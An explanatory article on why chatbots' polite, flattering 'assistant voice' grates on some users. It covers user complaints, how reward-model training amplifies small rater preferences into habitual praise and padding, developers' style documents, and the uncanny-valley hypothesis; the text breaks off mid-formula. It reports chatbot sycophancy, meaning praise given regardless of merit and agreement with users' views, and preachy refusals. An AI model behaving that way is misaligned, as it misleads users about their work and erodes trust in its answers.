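# The assistant voice of chatbots: why its tone grates on some users, and whether the uncanny valley explains it

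## What is the assistant voice, and what do users dislike about it?

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are chat assistants, which are programs that reply in ordinary language to whatever a person types or says. Each runs on a language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage plausibly. The developer trains this model further to answer people and carry out their requests, and the result is called a chat model.

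The assistant voice is a speaking style that chatbots from rival companies often share. It is polite, upbeat, cautious and eager to help. A typical reply opens with a compliment or a pleasantry, gives a cautious answer and closes with an offer of more help. Some users enjoy this style, while others find it grating. One possible explanation for the dislike is the uncanny valley, a hypothesis from robotics that liking rises with human likeness, drops sharply just short of fully human, then recovers. More ordinary explanations are that users dislike flattery, empty caution, a show of warmth or hearing the same thing too often.

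### A reply in assistant voice

The table gives two replies to someone who asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk sets. The first is an invented reply with every feature of the assistant voice, and the second is a bare answer.

| Part | Assistant voice | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Great question! | |
| Restated question | You'd like to know how long to boil an egg so that the yolk sets all the way through. | |
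| Hedge | Cooking times can vary depending on a number of factors, but in general | |
| Answer | ten minutes in boiling water will give you a firm yolk. | Ten minutes in boiling water. |
| Claim of feeling | I'm so excited for you to try it! | |
| Closing offer | Would you like some ideas for what to make with your eggs? | |

In the longer reply, 11 of the 65 words contain the answer, and the cook reads 34 others first. A real reply seldom has all six parts, but most regular users have probably seen each of them.

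The praise and the restated question form a preamble, which comes before the answer and contains none of it. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim. The hedge in the example is empty because it warns of factors without naming any. A cook could use a specific qualification, such as "Add a minute if the eggs are very large."

A register is a variety of language that goes with a situation, such as legal writing or customer-service talk, which the assistant voice resembles. Some of the dislike may come from the register not suiting the occasion. An offer of further ideas would sound normal from a shop assistant but odd at the end of a recipe. Ideas of politeness also differ between languages. In *Почему мы унижаем чат-ботов и чем это опасно для нас самих*, an article for the Russian site Lifehacker on why people are rude to chatbots, Копылова observes that over-polite AI replies often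 irritate Russian speakers, and guesses that this is because "we don't talk that way".

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to a thing, or designing a thing to invite this. The line about being excited is anthropomorphic design, and a user who believes the excitement is real is anthropomorphising the chatbot. People often use the word as an accusation. In October 2026, Anthropic changed its usage policy to forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Claude. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (CubicleZombie, 2026), on the technology site Slashdot, reported critics' objection that the rule anthropomorphises the model. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no evidence Claude can suffer, but argued that the uncertainty justifies precaution.

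Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, by agreeing with them or praising them. If the cook insisted on forty minutes and the assistant went along with it, that would also be sycophancy, even if the wording were dry. Obsequiousness, meaning flattery and visible eagerness to please, is the part of sycophancy that people can hear in the voice.

Trust, the stated belief that a system is dependable, also differs from reliance, which is acting on what it says. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn’t just hyping you up*, Assaf Asbag, chief technology officer of the voice-software company aiOla, finds ChatGPT "a bit too encouraging for my taste" but filters out the tone and attends to the content. A user like this may dislike the voice and still rely on the answers as much as ever.

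### What users object to

Flattery is the best-documented complaint. After an OpenAI update in April 2025 made ChatGPT more effusive, users reported lines such as "You're doing an amazing job!" in response to basic requests. Internet users called this "glazing". TechRadar objected that ChatGPT would give the same encouragement to someone with a world-changing idea and someone asking about three hours of TikTok in bed. People can't learn anything about their work from praise that everyone gets. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the model had become "annoying".

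The complaint continued after the update was gone. In a June TechRadar article, *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, Caddy (2026) named constant praise as the thing she disliked most about AI. TechRadar filed the article under Gemini and Claude as well as ChatGPT.

Servility overlaps with flattery, but a servile speaker can grovel without praising anybody. In *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, a piece for The Irish Times, Eastwood (2026) writes that asking ChatGPT to be less servile made it more so: "it just starts snivelling". Alan Bekker, co-founder of the conversational-AI company eSelf AI, had told TechRadar that an instruction about tone works against the model's original training, so the user cannot count on the result. Eastwood also took offence at the tone's implication that people want only reassurance and flattery.

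Padding is harder to isolate, because many of the words that a user would cut are also compliments. In TechRadar's article, it comes up only in Bekker's suggested remedy, which is to tell ChatGPT to be concise and neutral and to avoid superlatives. The restated question about the egg is a clearer example, because its nineteen words contain no flattery.

People who complain about a chatbot's false feeling are often worried about its effect on other people. Bekker worried that users who do not realise ChatGPT addresses everyone with the same enthusiasm come away with a "false sense of rapport" and the impression that the model cares about them. Asbag feared that people who use a chatbot for therapy or business advice would mistake its tone for understanding. Users who see through the warmth may still resent it, but that is a different complaint.

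Preaching means lecturing the user, often while declining a request. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on an analysis of American users' messages to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar services, reports that 8% of the messages in which users turned hostile followed a safety refusal or a lecture. Because this figure combines refusals with lectures, it may include users who were angry about being refused, however polite the reply was.

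Stock phrases are another feature of the assistant voice. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* lists 27 words and phrases typical of AI writing, including "delve", "tapestry", "testament" and "underscore", and reports that such language has become more common on the web since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The list fits essays and reports better than conversation, since it contains no greetings, compliments or offers of help. It also measures how often readers encounter the words, not how much they dislike them.

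### Users who enjoy the praise

Many users liked the same replies that others mocked in 2025. "It made me feel good, like it's my bestie," one of them told TechRadar. The article suggests that praise may matter most to people who hear little of it, because they are lonely or burnt out or lack confidence. A cheerful reply, available at any hour, can also give someone the small push they need to carry on with a half-finished side project.

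Users who enjoy the flattery may still recognise it. The user in the headline of Caddy's article calls it sycophantic but enjoys the "dopamine hits" anyway. People who notice the same flattery in a reply can therefore disagree about whether they want it.

There is a reasonable argument for pleasantries. Копылова compares polite words to a lubricant because they make conversation run more smoothly, even though they have no function in the task and everyone involved knows this. An employee will carry out a manager's order with or without a "please", and nobody accuses the manager of faking a request. By the same reasoning, "Great question!" would not have to be sincere to be welcome. The comparison holds for pleasantries but is weaker for compliments, because "Fantastic thinking!", unlike "please", is a judgement of an idea. The idea may be bad, and the person who had it may act on the judgement.

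Many people are also polite to chatbots. *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI* (Moore, 2026) adds that some even apologise. This does not prove that they enjoy the assistant's politeness, but it does suggest that many people find courtesy between human and machine natural. Bekker told TechRadar that users tend to give overly enthusiastic answers a "like". Even Asbag, who finds the tone excessive, still wanted the assistant to be pleasant, but in a way that was "intentional and appropriate".

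Becca Caddy wrote both TechRadar articles, so the testimony from contented users comes largely through one journalist. It shows that such users exist but not how many there are, and the same is true of the complaints.

### How common is the dislike?

Posts on social media cannot show how many users dislike the assistant voice. People choose whether to post, and someone who receives a mildly pleasant reply has little reason to share it. Absurd replies also spread further than ordinary ones. Most importantly, the number of complaints doesn't show what share of users are unhappy. If a service has 100 million users and one in a thousand posts a complaint, there will be 100,000 posts. That would look like widespread anger, but the count would be the same whether the other 99.9% were happy or irritated.

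A random sample avoids the problem. Pew used one for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which found chatbot use growing while views about AI tilted negative. According to Boing Boing's *Americans increasingly hate AI, but love chatting with it*, 5,119 US adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel answered in February. Almost half used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily, but only 16% thought AI would have a positive impact on society. Researchers could get a usable estimate of how common the dislike is by asking the 2,500 or so chatbot users in a sample like this a single question about tone.

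Those percentages also make complaints harder to interpret. Even if every optimist used chatbots, about two thirds of chatbot users would still not share their optimism. Some complaints about a servile or phoney tone may come from a low opinion of AI in general more than from the tone itself.

### The swearing figure of November 2026

In November 2026 the analytics company Searchable announced that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, a figure that looks like a measure of dislike. Cawley (2026) soon reported the finding in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, as did foreign outlets such as Russia's CNews in *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026). *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, from the local American radio station NEWStalk 870, called the research a survey.

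Searchable sponsored and ran the study itself. It analysed what people had written to chatbots instead of surveying them, so there is no question wording to examine. The sample was 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, according to 24 Канал's Ukrainian report *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*. The company's content and digital-PR leads provided the commentary, which suggests that publicity was part of the purpose. Whether the senders are representative depends on how the company obtained the messages and from whom, not on how many messages there were.

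The 33% also includes people who had only one outburst in twelve months. The other headline measure gives a better sense of scale. Of every 10,000 words Americans typed or spoke to the chatbots, 19.1 were derogatory, or about one in 520.

Judging by the reported causes, tone was mostly not the reason for the hostile messages. 葉 attributes 52% of them to failures of the work itself, in which the chatbot ignored instructions, gave a wrong or made-up answer, or misunderstood the request. Refusals and preaching, at 8%, are the only reported causes related to the voice. Flattery, servility and false cheer are not among the reported causes. They could account for some of the other 40% of hostile messages, but so could anything else.

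People also swear for reasons that have little to do with whether they like the chatbot. CNews says that rude users hope to get their result sooner. Копылова points out that people curse at a slow washing machine, which has no tone of voice. 葉 reports that users between 35 and 44 swore more than those between 18 and 24, whereas in the Pew survey younger adults were more likely to hold negative opinions of AI, so swearing and disapproval may be different things. The Searchable figure is fair evidence that chatbots frustrate people, but very weak evidence about the assistant voice.

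### Four reactions that "grating" covers

A user who calls the voice grating may find it eerie, annoying, untrustworthy or boring. These reactions have different causes, so a change that relieves one may not relieve another.

Uncanny-valley studies measure eeriness, an uneasy feeling. If the assistant voice were eerie, it would disturb people by being almost human, and either a plainly mechanical voice or a perfectly human one should help. The critics above used the words "annoying", "servile", "sycophantic" and "snivelling", none of which means creepy. This is only slight evidence against the uncanny valley explanation, because the words come from a handful of journalists and people do not always name their feelings accurately.

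We don't need a theory of human likeness to explain the annoyance. The cook wants a number and has to read 34 words to reach it, or asks for a plain tone and gets an apology. Removing the preamble should fix much of this, whether or not the remaining sentence sounds human.

A user who has learned to discount an assistant's praise may also begin to discount its answers. Praising selectively and telling users when an idea is poor should help. Shortening the reply would not, because even a two-word compliment is uninformative if every idea receives it.

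People get bored of a phrase only after seeing it repeatedly. The New York Times' *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, a column from 2024, complained that companies had made their chatbots "as predictable and unexciting as possible" and found the result "a bit sad". Two years later, Eastwood made a similar complaint, comparing AI to Botox, without a wrinkle or a jagged edge. A more varied voice might relieve this boredom even if it flattered users just as much. An experiment that shows each person one reply and asks how much they like it will miss boredom almost entirely, and it won't distinguish between the other three reactions, because it will record them all as the same low score.

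## How did chat assistants come to talk this way?

Developers train their models on judgements of which reply is better, and this can turn a mild preference for praise or padding in those judgements into a habit in the model. Developers also decide how an assistant should sound and write this into public documents and into instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Most of the flattery seems to come from training, while the friendliness and the offers of more help are partly deliberate.

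### Example dialogues

Developers call a language model a base model before they train it to answer people. A base model can only continue a passage. If the passage is a question about boiling eggs, the model may answer it, or it may add five more questions, as on a page of frequently asked questions.

They then train the base model on example dialogues, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to predict each example reply word by word, so it picks up the manner of the examples as well as their content. If the writers greeted the user and ended by offering help, the model will tend to do the same. A base model can already sound human because people wrote most of the text it learned from. Fine-tuning then selects and shapes the tone that users hear.

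In a 2025 account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it fine-tunes the base model on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models". The use of existing models may be one reason the voice persists, because a new model that learns from an older model's replies can inherit its stock phrases, even if nobody at the company would choose them today. Rival assistants would also sound alike if companies trained on each other's output, but OpenAI did not say whose models it meant.

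### Choices between two replies

An example dialogue shows the model one good reply but not how much worse another would have been. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a rater reads a question and two replies and picks the better reply. The record usually contains the choice but not the reason, so a rater who chose a reply for its accurate cooking time and one who chose it for its compliment may leave identical data.

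People cannot judge every reply that a model writes during training. Developers use the recorded choices to train a reward model, which takes a question and a reply and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. If reply A has the score *r*<sub>A</sub> and reply B the score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a rater prefers A is

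$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.4 gives 60%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If two replies are equally good except that one opens with praise, and raters pick that one 60 times out of 100, the praise adds about 0.4 points to its score.

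In the last step, optimisation, the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Left unchecked, this could make the chat model drift towards bizarre replies that happen to score well, so developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its behaviour before this step. They choose the weight of the penalty, usually written β.

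### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose that 10% of a model's replies open with praise before optimisation, that praise earns 0.4 points of extra reward, and that the replies are otherwise equally good. Let *p* be the share that open with praise afterwards. The training then looks for the *p* that maximises

$$0.4p-\beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{0.1}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.9}\right]$$

The first term is the average extra reward from praise. The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero if the model still praises 10% of the time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

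$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times e^{0.4/\beta}$$

The new odds of praise are the old odds multiplied by *e* to the power 0.4/β. If β is 0.1, the multiplier is *e*<sup>4</sup>, or about 55. The old odds were one to nine, so the new odds are about six to one. The optimal model then opens with praise about 86% of the time, even though the raters preferred praise in only three comparisons out of five and none of them may have wanted an assistant that praises almost everybody.

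The optimisation raises the score rather than reproducing the raters' 60%, and a compliment adds the same 0.4 points to every reply with almost no effort. The table shows the results for other preferences and penalty weights, always starting from 10%.

| Raters who pick the praising reply | Extra reward for praise | Replies with praise, β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.4 | 1.5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
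| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 52% | 0.1 | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |

The same training would almost eliminate praise if raters mildly disliked it. The arithmetic therefore explains how a small preference grows, but not why raters would favor praise.

The 86% is also an illustration, not a measurement of any real assistant. Developers often stop training before the model reaches the optimum, and praise probably raises the reward more after some questions than after others. Doubling the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.2 also cuts the share of praising replies from 86% to 45%, even though the raters' preferences stay the same.

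### Do raters really prefer flattery and padding?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and models favour five features common in AI replies: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Length and sycophancy correspond to the complaints about padding and flattery, and vagueness closely resembles the empty hedge.

Long replies often contain more information, so counting how often raters choose them would not show that raters like length itself. The researchers therefore made pairs of replies that differed, as far as possible, in only one feature. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a reply to a question, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, rather than using the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

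Most of the questions about length, structure and jargon came from real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. They told GPT-4o to make the reply more agreeable by validating the user's view and mirroring the user's language, without overdoing it. The test therefore mostly covers tactful agreement, and people might react differently to a blunt "Great question!"

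Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were paid online workers in the United States and Britain. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge of language technology. Four reward models and three chat models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then evaluated the same pairs.

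The models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The size of the gap depended on the feature:

- **Length:** reward models preferred the longer reply 60.1% of the time, and people 33.7%.
- **Jargon:** reward models preferred the more technical reply 47.5% of the time, and people 20.9%.
- **Vagueness:** reward models preferred the vaguer reply about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.
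- **Structure:** reward models preferred the more structured reply 89.5% of the time, but here people mostly agreed with them.

The results for length fit the complaint about padding well. Given a direct choice, most people preferred the shorter reply, but a chat model trained on these reward models' scores would have learned to write the longer one.

The pattern was different for sycophancy. People chose the sycophantic reply about half the time and reward models slightly less often, while the chat models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. The reward models were trained on recorded preferences, so they seem to have reproduced the raters' own tolerance of flattery without exaggerating it. If so, the raters' taste is part of the cause, and a more accurate reward model would not remove it.

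An even split is still weak evidence that people like sycophancy. Under the Bradley-Terry model it corresponds to no extra reward, and in the example above the share of praising replies would stay at 10%. But an average of 50% can result from strong preferences in opposite directions. If raters like agreement about art but dislike it about medicine, a chat model can learn to agree with people about art.

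The judges also disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, and agreement on the sycophancy pairs averaged 74.1%. Random votes would average 75%. The judges may have had opposite tastes, like the users who enjoy ChatGPT's praise and those who mock it, or they may have barely noticed the difference, and the votes don't show which. Because the majority was often only two to one, the reward models' 40.6% disagreement with it on this feature is hard to interpret.

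The chat models' much stronger preference for sycophantic replies matters because developers increasingly use models in place of human raters. If a judge picks the sycophantic reply 80% of the time, the extra reward for sycophancy is about 1.4 points. With the same starting point and penalty as before, practically every reply would become sycophantic. This may not happen in practice, because the researchers simply asked which response was better, and developers can give a model judge more careful instructions.

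### How reward models learn the wrong lesson

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the origin of these preferences in the training data. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons that many of the best open reward models use. Such shared data is another possible reason why assistants from different developers sound similar.

The researchers examined 2,500 of the comparisons. When only one of the two replies was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers isolated jargon, people chose it only 20.9% of the time. This is probably because jargon often comes with expertise in ordinary replies, so the annotators were choosing the expertise while the reward models learned to score jargon higher.

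Parts of the assistant voice could have spread in the same way. Careful replies may contain more hedges, and diligent writers may be more likely to end with an offer of help. Raters who preferred care and diligence would then have rewarded the hedges and offers even if they liked neither. The study did not test hedges or closing offers, so this is a conjecture.

On average, people slightly disliked the five features, while a strong reward model moderately favored them. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

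The researchers proposed training reward models not to give points for these features. For each feature, they took comparisons from the training data in which neither reply had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing reply. In the resulting examples, a vague reply might lose to a specific one. They made between 500 and 1,000 such examples for each feature and trained the reward models further on them.

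Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement was on vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. It fell by only 3.4 points for length.

For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had already favoured sycophantic replies less often than people did. With only 100 pairs, the true change could be anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of almost 19. The researchers also did not train a chat assistant on the repaired scores to find out whether it would sound different.

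### What OpenAI asks for

Developers also choose a voice on purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of a document on how the company's models should behave, and listed tone, personality and response length among the things to shape. Interconnects' commentary on that draft, *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, highlighted OpenAI's plan to explore how far models could learn directly from the document. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, on the February 2025 version, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

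The version of 27 October 2025 is much more detailed. In it, OpenAI (2025) gives rules for the assistant and sample replies labeled as compliant or as violations. The table lists the parts of the egg reply from the previous section alongside these rules.

| Part of the reply | OpenAI's rule | From a sample reply that OpenAI approves |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Help users instead of flattering them | "It's a good question!" |
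| Restated question | Do not repeat substantial parts of the request | "Nice! I hope your dog's having a great day." |
| Hedge | Express uncertainty if it should affect what the user does, and avoid excessive hedging | "Estimates suggest that over 100 species of megafauna went extinct" |
| Claim of feeling | Do not pretend to have feelings | "Thanks for the kind words — it means a lot." |
| Closing offer | Follow-up questions are welcome in live conversation | "Anything else I can help you with?" |

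OpenAI wants the assistant to be a "firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise", and rules out white lies. But an approved reply to a user who asks whether the assistant is conscious opens with "It's a good question!", and an approved reply to one who asks why it won't write erotica opens with "Good question!"

The samples show that OpenAI's rule against sycophancy is mainly about honesty. In one, a user asks for an opinion of a haiku about eating McDonald's in a hotel room. The approved reply opens with a paragraph of compliments, suggests an improvement and mentions that the poem does not follow the usual syllable pattern. The rejected reply is just as complimentary, and OpenAI's only stated objection is that it doesn't mention the syllable pattern. An assistant could therefore follow the rule and still sound obsequious, as long as it mentioned the faults.

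OpenAI's rules on hedging are closer to what critics of the voice want. The company prefers a confident answer to a hedged one when the answer is right, and a hedged answer when it is wrong. It advises against remarks such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", repeated apologies and reminders that the speaker is an AI, because they waste time and users may find them condescending. It also says refusals should never be "preachy".

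OpenAI deliberately makes its assistant warm. It asks for "frank, genuine friendliness, rather than veering saccharine or lapsing into therapy speak", and by default it wants the assistant to sound like a colleague, not a close friend. In one sample, a user asks how two apps can agree on a secret key over an open network. OpenAI rejects an accurate explanation for its "dry tone" and another for being "performative", with numbers that "whirl around" in a "mathematical dance". The approved reply begins "That's the clever part!" and, near the end, asks whether the user has ever looked at network traffic.

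The same document has less consistent guidance on feelings. OpenAI writes that the assistant should not pretend to have them, but also that the assistant "genuinely enjoys" getting closer to the truth. When a user calls it their favourite AI, the assistant in the approved reply says "it means a lot" and looks forward to many more conversations. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant says being a favourite "doesn't mean much to me", because that "deflects the compliment". OpenAI seems to treat the approved line as a pleasantry, like "fine, thanks", but users who object to false feeling would probably object to it.

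OpenAI asks for thorough answers without uninformative or redundant text, which wastes users' time and the money of developers who pay per token (a word or part of a word). A simple factual question should get a simple answer, such as "Paris is the capital of France." The right reply to the cook by this standard would be close to "Ten minutes in boiling water."

The samples could matter even though there are few of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that they are meant to demonstrate "the desired style of response" as well as the rule. The Model Spec is written mainly for people, and OpenAI does not disclose how it uses the samples in training. But anyone who took them as a guide would learn to open with a friendly remark and close with a question.

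OpenAI has since updated the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the 18 December 2025 version added principles for teenage users, and the 18 August 2026 version clarified how assistants should treat false premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The company's summaries of these two updates list no new rule on flattery, general warmth or length.

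### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' guidelines, quotes the company's aim that Claude should have traits such as "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness". In the original version of Anthropic's method, a model judges which reply better fits a written principle, and its choices replace those of a human rater. The constitution can therefore influence training directly, and a principle against flattery might offset a model judge's bias toward it.

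OpenAI and Anthropic want similar things from their assistants' voices. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people and treats needless caveats and unrequested moralising as faults. Neither company asks for the bare, impersonal style of a reference book. ChatGPT and Claude may therefore sound alike partly because their designers made the same choice.

### System prompts

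A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's first message. The user normally doesn't see it. The company can change the assistant's voice quickly by editing the prompt, because this requires no new training.

In April 2025, an update that added users' thumbs-up ratings to the training signals made ChatGPT flatter people, and OpenAI first responded by changing the system prompt. The company does not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, but Willison compared leaked copies from before and after this change. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one had instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

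OpenAI later said that the old instruction was not the cause, though Willison had at first thought it was. Other observers reported that it had been in the prompt long before the problem appeared. The new wording was a temporary measure while OpenAI went back to the previous model. A system prompt can suppress a habit that came from training without removing it.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4, it tells the model never to start a reply by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating, and to respond directly instead. A company would have little reason to write this unless its trained model tended to open with praise.

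System prompts can also make a chatbot friendlier. In January 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model's default personality "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone to the context. Users could already choose a different base style in the settings and adjust the amount of warmth and emoji.

### Where practice departs from the documents

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. They wrote 596 test prompts with models' help and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the replies from 1 to 7, counting only 6 and 7 as compliant. GPT-4o, the model behind the flattery of April 2025, complied in 72% of cases. GPT-5 Thinking did best, with 89%, and the newer GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 84% and 87%.

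These figures cover everything from safety to formatting, so they can't show how often a model broke the rules on tone. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. A model judge might also miss flattery in a reply, although this one had the rules and a short marking guide.

OpenAI gives several reasons for the remaining gap. Training may lag behind a new version of the document, and it cannot cover every situation that users create. A model may also produce the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Training can also accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the document, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. For example, a reward model that favours longer answers would teach the chat model to pad them, even if the document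 discouraged redundant text.

OpenAI's later updates show which habits persisted despite its rules. The October 2025 document already advised against excessive disclaimers, but in March 2026 OpenAI was still reducing "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant. Less than two weeks later it cut back on teasers such as "If you want…" at the end of replies. In May it changed GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer answers that were too long or had too many bullet points. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured both length and list formatting.

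Anthropic has found departures too. In a 2026 study, which Willison quotes, it used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Questions about these two subjects seldom have an answer that anyone can check, so a rater comparing two replies may have little to go on except how agreeable each sounds.

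## What does the uncanny valley claim, and can it apply to written words?

The uncanny valley hypothesis began with robots and artificial limbs. A written reply has no face, skin or hands, so the hypothesis may not apply to chatbots.

### Mori's essay

Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, described the valley in a 1970 essay for an obscure Japanese journal called *Energy*, and almost nobody paid attention. According to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012), the English term first appeared in a 1978 book about robots by Jasia Reichardt. The first authorised English translation of the essay, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), came out 42 years after the original.

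Mori drew a graph with human likeness on the horizontal axis. On the vertical axis he put *shinwakan*, an unusual Japanese word that his translators render as "affinity". As things become more like humans, affinity first rises, then drops below zero, and finally climbs to its highest point. Mori placed several examples along this curve:

- An industrial robot has no face or legs, and people feel hardly any affinity for it.
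- A toy robot has a face, arms and legs, and children grow attached to it. It stands halfway up the first hill.
- A realistic prosthetic hand lies near the bottom of the valley. It may have veins and fingerprints, but anyone who shakes it feels a cold, limp grip and realises that it is artificial.
- A bunraku puppet, from traditional Japanese theatre, is on the far slope. It looks less real than the hand from close up, but an audience at some distance becomes absorbed in its movements.
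- A healthy person is at the top of the second hill.

Mori believed that movement makes the slopes steeper. He described a robot with 29 pairs of artificial face muscles, shown at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, whose smile turned creepy at half speed. He also put corpses in the valley, and guessed that the eerie feeling is part of an instinct that protects people from nearby dangers such as dead bodies. He advised designers to aim for the first hill, for example by making an elegant wooden hand instead of a lifelike one.

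Mori's essay contains no measurements. He relied on his own observations and on imagined scenes, such as a craftsman who goes downstairs at night and finds his mannequins moving. He presented the curve as a proposal and called for an accurate map of the valley.

Researchers began testing the idea experimentally in the mid-2000s, with mixed results. In one of the more careful studies, *Uncanny but not confusing* (Mathur, Reichling and colleagues, 2020), 358 participants viewed photographs of 122 robots and 60 people, all with neutral expressions. They rated how human each face looked and how pleasant or creepy the robot or person would be to interact with, both on scales from −100 to 100. Liking rose to −18 for very mechanical faces, fell to −67 for faces at −24 on the human-likeness scale, and then rose to 60 for faces almost indistinguishable from human ones.

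This is the shape Mori drew, with two differences. The faces at the lowest point still look more mechanical than human, and are not near-perfect copies. The first hill is also below zero, so people mildly disliked even the robots that Mori's advice would favour.

### Why affinity might fall

The oldest explanation comes from Ernst Jentsch, a German psychiatrist, who suggested in 1906 that people feel uneasy when they cannot tell whether something is alive or human. If he was right, the most ambiguous faces should be the most unpleasant. Mathur and colleagues tested this by asking participants to sort the faces quickly into robots and humans. Participants were evenly split at 42 on the human-likeness scale, far from the low point at −24. They almost always recognised the most disliked faces as robots, and on average they did not dislike the most ambiguous ones.

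A second explanation is that some features look or sound more human than others, such as when a realistic face speaks in a synthetic voice. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, tested this with photographs and computer models of six people, two animals and four objects. They blended each photograph with its model in 17 ways. In some versions every feature was equally real, while in others real eyes and a real mouth appeared in computer-generated skin, or the reverse. Their 548 participants found the mismatched people and animals eerier than the evenly blended ones, but mismatches did not make a camera or a washing machine eerier. The most ambiguous images were again not the eeriest.

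In *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015) also found more support for mismatched cues than for uncertain categories. But mismatch may not be the best explanation even for pictures. In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) compared the predictions of nine types of theory with 136 people's ratings. The configural processing theory, which attributes the eeriness to people's sensitivity to the size and position of features, correctly predicted eight of the nine significant effects. People may notice, for example, that eyes are set slightly too far apart. A version of the idea that atypical things are eerie, especially if they look human, did equally well.

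The third explanation comes from the American psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who argued in 2012 that a human-looking machine is unnerving because people attribute feelings to it. They distinguished agency, the capacity to act and exercise self-control, from experience, the capacity to feel and sense. People readily accept that a machine can act but do not expect it to feel. Ratajczyk (2025) reports in *Perceiving Artificial Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the valley, that Gray and Wegner showed that beliefs about experience in particular affect how uncanny an agent seems. Their explanation is the easiest of the three to extend to text because it depends least on appearance.

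### Moore's model

In 2012 Roger Moore, a speech researcher, proposed a mathematical model in which both categories and conflicting cues matter. Its central formula is

$$F[S]=p(S)-k\,V[S]$$

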